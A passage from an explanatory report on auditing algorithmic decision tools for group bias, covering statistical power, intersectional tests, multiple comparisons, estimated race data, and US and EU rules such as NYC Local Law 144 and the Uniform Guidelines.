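The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 7 points. If the examiner finds a gap of 5 points, the true gap could plausibly be from 2 points in the opposite direction to 12 points, so the result is compatible with no bias. If the true gap is 5 points, an audit of this size will find a significant difference only about 29 percent of the time.

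The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty because good predictions make the errors less variable. If the program correctly gives half of the patients a risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, the standard error is 3.2 points, which is still too large.

Adding patients from group A would barely reduce the standard error. Even with a million of them, it would be 3.2 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 patients in group B. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap, the examiner would need about 1,900 patients from group B alongside the 1,000 from group A, or about 1,300 from each group.

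Even fewer patients have scores near the cutoff. If 150 patients in group A and 30 in group B have scores close to 40 percent, and 30 percent of them return, the margin of error for the gap between the groups is 18 points. The examiner also cannot estimate a separate gap for each hospital, because there are only 17 group B patients per hospital on average, but can estimate an average gap within hospitals.

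Reporting "no significant difference" from this audit would mislead the hospitals. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Ferrara uses ordinary significance tests for large groups. For small groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior assumption. The prior can strongly affect the result in a small group, so an examiner should report the results under different priors.

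Ferrara also criticizes fixed thresholds, such as the *four-fifths rule* in US employment practice, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 percent of applicants from every group in the long run, a group of 20 applicants will still fall below the threshold by chance about a quarter of the time. If another tool selects 30 percent of 2,000 applicants from one group and 25 percent of 2,000 from another, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, although chance would very rarely produce such a difference.

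### Intersecting groups

Suk and Han (2024), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*, extend their DAF method to groups that combine attributes, such as Black women. They define *interactive DAF* as a group difference in decisions that depends on membership of another group, among people with the same fair attribute. With two yes-or-no group variables, G1 and G2, and a fair attribute W, they fit

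log[p / (1 − p)] = b0 + b1W + b2G1 + b3G2 + b4WG1 + b5WG2 + b6G1G2 + b7WG1G2

where p is the chance of a favorable decision. Interactive DAF is present if b6 or b7 differs from zero.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how the examiner measures the difference. Suppose a lender approves these shares of applicants with the same fair attribute:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80% | 60% |
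| Black applicants | 60% | 40% |

The gap between men and women is 20 percentage points in both rows, so there is no interaction on that scale. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.75 among White applicants and 0.67 among Black applicants, which suggests that Black women face an extra disadvantage. The odds ratios are 0.38 among White applicants and 0.44 among Black applicants, which suggests that White women face the extra disadvantage. Suk and Han let researchers choose the measure, so an examiner should choose it before seeing the data. Percentage points are the easiest to defend because they show how many people lose a loan.

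Interactions also take far more data to detect. To test for an interaction with sex in the hospital example, the examiner must compare the A–B gap among women with the A–B gap among men. If half of each group are women, the standard error of that comparison is 7.1 points, twice that of the overall A–B gap, so the examiner needs four times as many patients for the same precision.

In Suk and Han's simulations, the regression test detected interactive DAF in 80 percent of trials with 500 people in each of four subgroups, and in 98 percent with 1,000. A *regularized* version, which shrinks weak effects to zero, detected it in 44 to 48 percent of trials with 500 per subgroup and 78 to 83 percent with 1,000. Suk and Han expect the regularized version to be more useful with many group variables, but their simulations had only two.

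They also applied both methods to the kindergarten data. The ordinary test found no interactive DAF by race and gender at any cutoff, but the regularized version found it at some. Small numbers are again a problem, because probably no more than a few dozen of the 663 Black girls in the sample were above the cutoff.

Suk and Han's clearest example is a program that recommended Colombian students for conditional cash payments. It recommended about 75 percent of most groups but only 59 percent of girls who were older than usual for their grade. The difference was small among the poorest students and grew as poverty fell. They conclude that the program discriminates, but that conclusion depends on treating poverty as the only legitimate reason for a recommendation. The program's developers wanted to find the best recommendation for each student, and the payments may help older girls less. A more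 detailed analysis used the difference between a student's age and the usual age for the grade. It ranged from 14 years below to 52 years above, so some records were evidently wrong.

### Many tests on overlapping groups

An examiner who compares ten pairs of groups at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.5 percent here. In the hospital example, a gap would then have to reach 10 points instead of 7 to count as significant.

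Audit comparisons are rarely independent, because the same person belongs to a sex, a race and an income group. An and Kim simulated a 20-question test taken by 1,000 people and found that the Bonferroni correction was too strict when groups overlapped, which makes real DIF harder to find. Their alternative, a *parametric bootstrap*, works as follows:

1. Fit a model in which the question has no DIF.
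2. Use it to simulate new answers to that question, leaving everyone's groups and other answers unchanged.
3. Run all the group comparisons on the simulated data and record the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no DIF).
4. Repeat many times. A real p-value counts as significant only if it is lower than about 95 percent of the recorded values.

This kept the chance of at least one false alarm close to 5 percent however much the groups overlapped. The same approach could work for Cleary's test if an examiner simulated outcomes from the common regression line.

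Overlap between groups, such as those defined by race and income, can also make a difference by one trait look like a difference by the other. Suppose 70 percent of high-income and 60 percent of low-income test takers of equal ability answer a question correctly, whatever their race. If 80 percent of White and 40 percent of Black test takers have high incomes, their success rates are 68 and 64 percent, and the question seems to have DIF by race. An and Kim correct for this by including the income difference in the simulated data and testing whether the racial difference is larger than the income difference alone would produce.

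That correction requires the examiner to decide which difference is the real source. If income and race both matter, the estimate for income will include some of the effect of race. If the examiner chooses income only because its test was significant, its estimate will tend to be too large, which makes a racial difference harder to find. An and Kim therefore recommend setting the plan in advance. An examiner should also report the uncorrected gap, because Black test takers lose those 4 points whatever the cause.

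When there are too many combinations to list, a program can search them. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, compare a protected group's results with those expected from similar people outside the group, then search for the subgroup with the strongest evidence of a difference. Because any such search will find something, they compare its strongest result with the strongest results the same search finds when there is no bias. In their simulations, their method located planted biases more accurately than two other methods.

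A search can't make up for a small sample, however. FairTree, for example, missed most of the errors planted in a group of 50. Boxer and colleagues' search compares people with the same recorded characteristics, so if those include the hospital, it will miss gaps that come from differences between hospitals.

### When group membership is a guess

Many institutions do not record race or ethnicity, so examiners estimate it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with the racial and ethnic makeup of a person's neighborhood. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The examiner can then count someone with an 80 percent probability of belonging to a group as 0.8 of a member of that group.

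These estimates can be accurate on average and still give the wrong gap. Suppose an examiner knows only that a lender's applicants come from two equally large districts:

| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants in group B | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 54% | 66% |

Weighting everyone by probability gives an approval rate of 63.6 percent for group A and 56.4 percent for group B, a gap of about 7 points. This gap is correct if the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each district. But the table would look the same if the lender approved 70 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B in both districts, a gap of 20 points. The method gives all neighbors the same probability, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

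In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) show that the error depends on how wrong the probabilities are, on average, among people with each result. In the second case, the estimated probability of belonging to group B is about 5 points too high among approved applicants and 8 points too low among refused ones. These modest errors make the estimated gap almost two thirds smaller than the true gap.

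The examiner can't observe those errors without knowing people's actual groups. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore recommend a *sensitivity analysis*, which assumes a range of plausible errors and reports the resulting range of gaps. If the institution allows it, a better solution is to ask a random sample of people which group they belong to and use their answers to estimate the errors.

### What laws and professional guidance require

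New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent auditor to examine automated hiring tools every year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish these ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The city does not accept guesses about people's sex, race or ethnicity, and the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data.

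This calculation uses no outcomes, so it can't detect predictive bias. The clerks' test from the first section would have a ratio of about a third for men, even though it predicts job ratings correctly for both sexes.

The method for tools that output scores has another weakness, because the auditor calculates the share of each group above the median score, not above the employer's cutoff. Suppose two groups both average 50, with standard deviations of 15 and 10. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 70, it will interview 9 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second.

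#### The Uniform Guidelines

Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. The Guidelines use the four-fifths rule to identify adverse impact, and an employer whose selection process has such an impact must show that the process is valid. To check for predictive bias, the employer should also generally investigate, where a study is feasible, whether a group's lower scores correspond to lower job performance, which is essentially what Cleary's test examines.

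The federal government is now abandoning the Guidelines. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The law firm Ogletree reports that the office also found their validation requirements inconsistent with the statute. The government's personnel office dropped its references to the Guidelines effective July 31, a change that the law firm NT Lakis expects to have little effect on private employers. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the department's own version on October 26.

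The most important version for private employers is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's). According to Ogletree's account of its agenda, the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive part from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII. After the June opinion, a lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, pointed out that workers could still sue over adverse impact.

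Auditors may also lose data. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports contain only totals, so auditors cannot link them to individual scores, and the applicant records that employers keep under the Guidelines are more useful. Some state laws may also require employers to collect data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

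#### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before that law had taken effect. Businesses had complained about its requirements for risk management and impact assessments. The new law covers technology that uses personal data to produce predictions, scores or rankings for important decisions. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the new compliance date. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes a shift toward disclosure and consumer rights. The duties it lists include notices and record-keeping, but no statistical test for bias.

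The state's detailed rules were still a draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

The EU AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and document accuracy for specific groups where appropriate. The act also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require Cleary's test or any selection ratio, so a provider could report equal overall accuracy for two groups while overpredicting for one and underpredicting for the other. The providers' duties were due to apply from August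 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

#### Professional guidance

SIOP's *Principles* recommend the regression test for predictive bias when there is reason to suspect a difference and the data are adequate. They treat DIF analysis as optional in employment, where samples are often small. The *Principles* are not law, and neither are SIOP's 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments, which call for accurate prediction of job performance, consistent scores, fairness, and enough documentation for an audit.

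The psychologists Richard Landers and Tara Behrend proposed a broader audit with 12 components in *Auditing the AI Auditors* (2023). Six concern the model's source data, design, development, features, processes and outputs. Three concern how the tool's users, the people it affects and outside observers understand it. The other three (cultural context, respect for persons and the quality of the developer's research) apply throughout the audit.

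In this framework, Cleary's test belongs under outputs, and a comparison of input features belongs under features. An auditor following the framework would also ask whether the developer tested the model on new people, which a table of selection rates cannot show. But the framework sets no thresholds or sample sizes, so two auditors could follow it and reach different conclusions. It also requires more cooperation from the developer than Cleary's test does.

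| Rule or guidance | Selection rates by group | Evidence of predictive bias |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Required every year | Not required |
| Uniform Guidelines | Required | Expected where there is adverse impact and a study is feasible |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Not among the main duties | Not among the main duties |
| EU AI Act | Not required | Accuracy by group where appropriate, with no set test |
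| SIOP's *Principles* | Left mainly to employment law | Recommended where there is reason and enough data |
| Landers and Behrend | Part of a wider review | Part of a wider review |

A New York employer that wants to check for predictive bias must therefore commission a separate analysis, and few have enough data for one. Suppose a company hires 100 people from group A and 20 from group B, and later rates their work. The margin of error for the difference in average prediction error would be nearly half a standard deviation of the ratings. The tool's vendor could reduce the margin to about 0.07 standard deviations by pooling the records of fifty such companies, provided that supervisors at all of them used the ratings in the same way.
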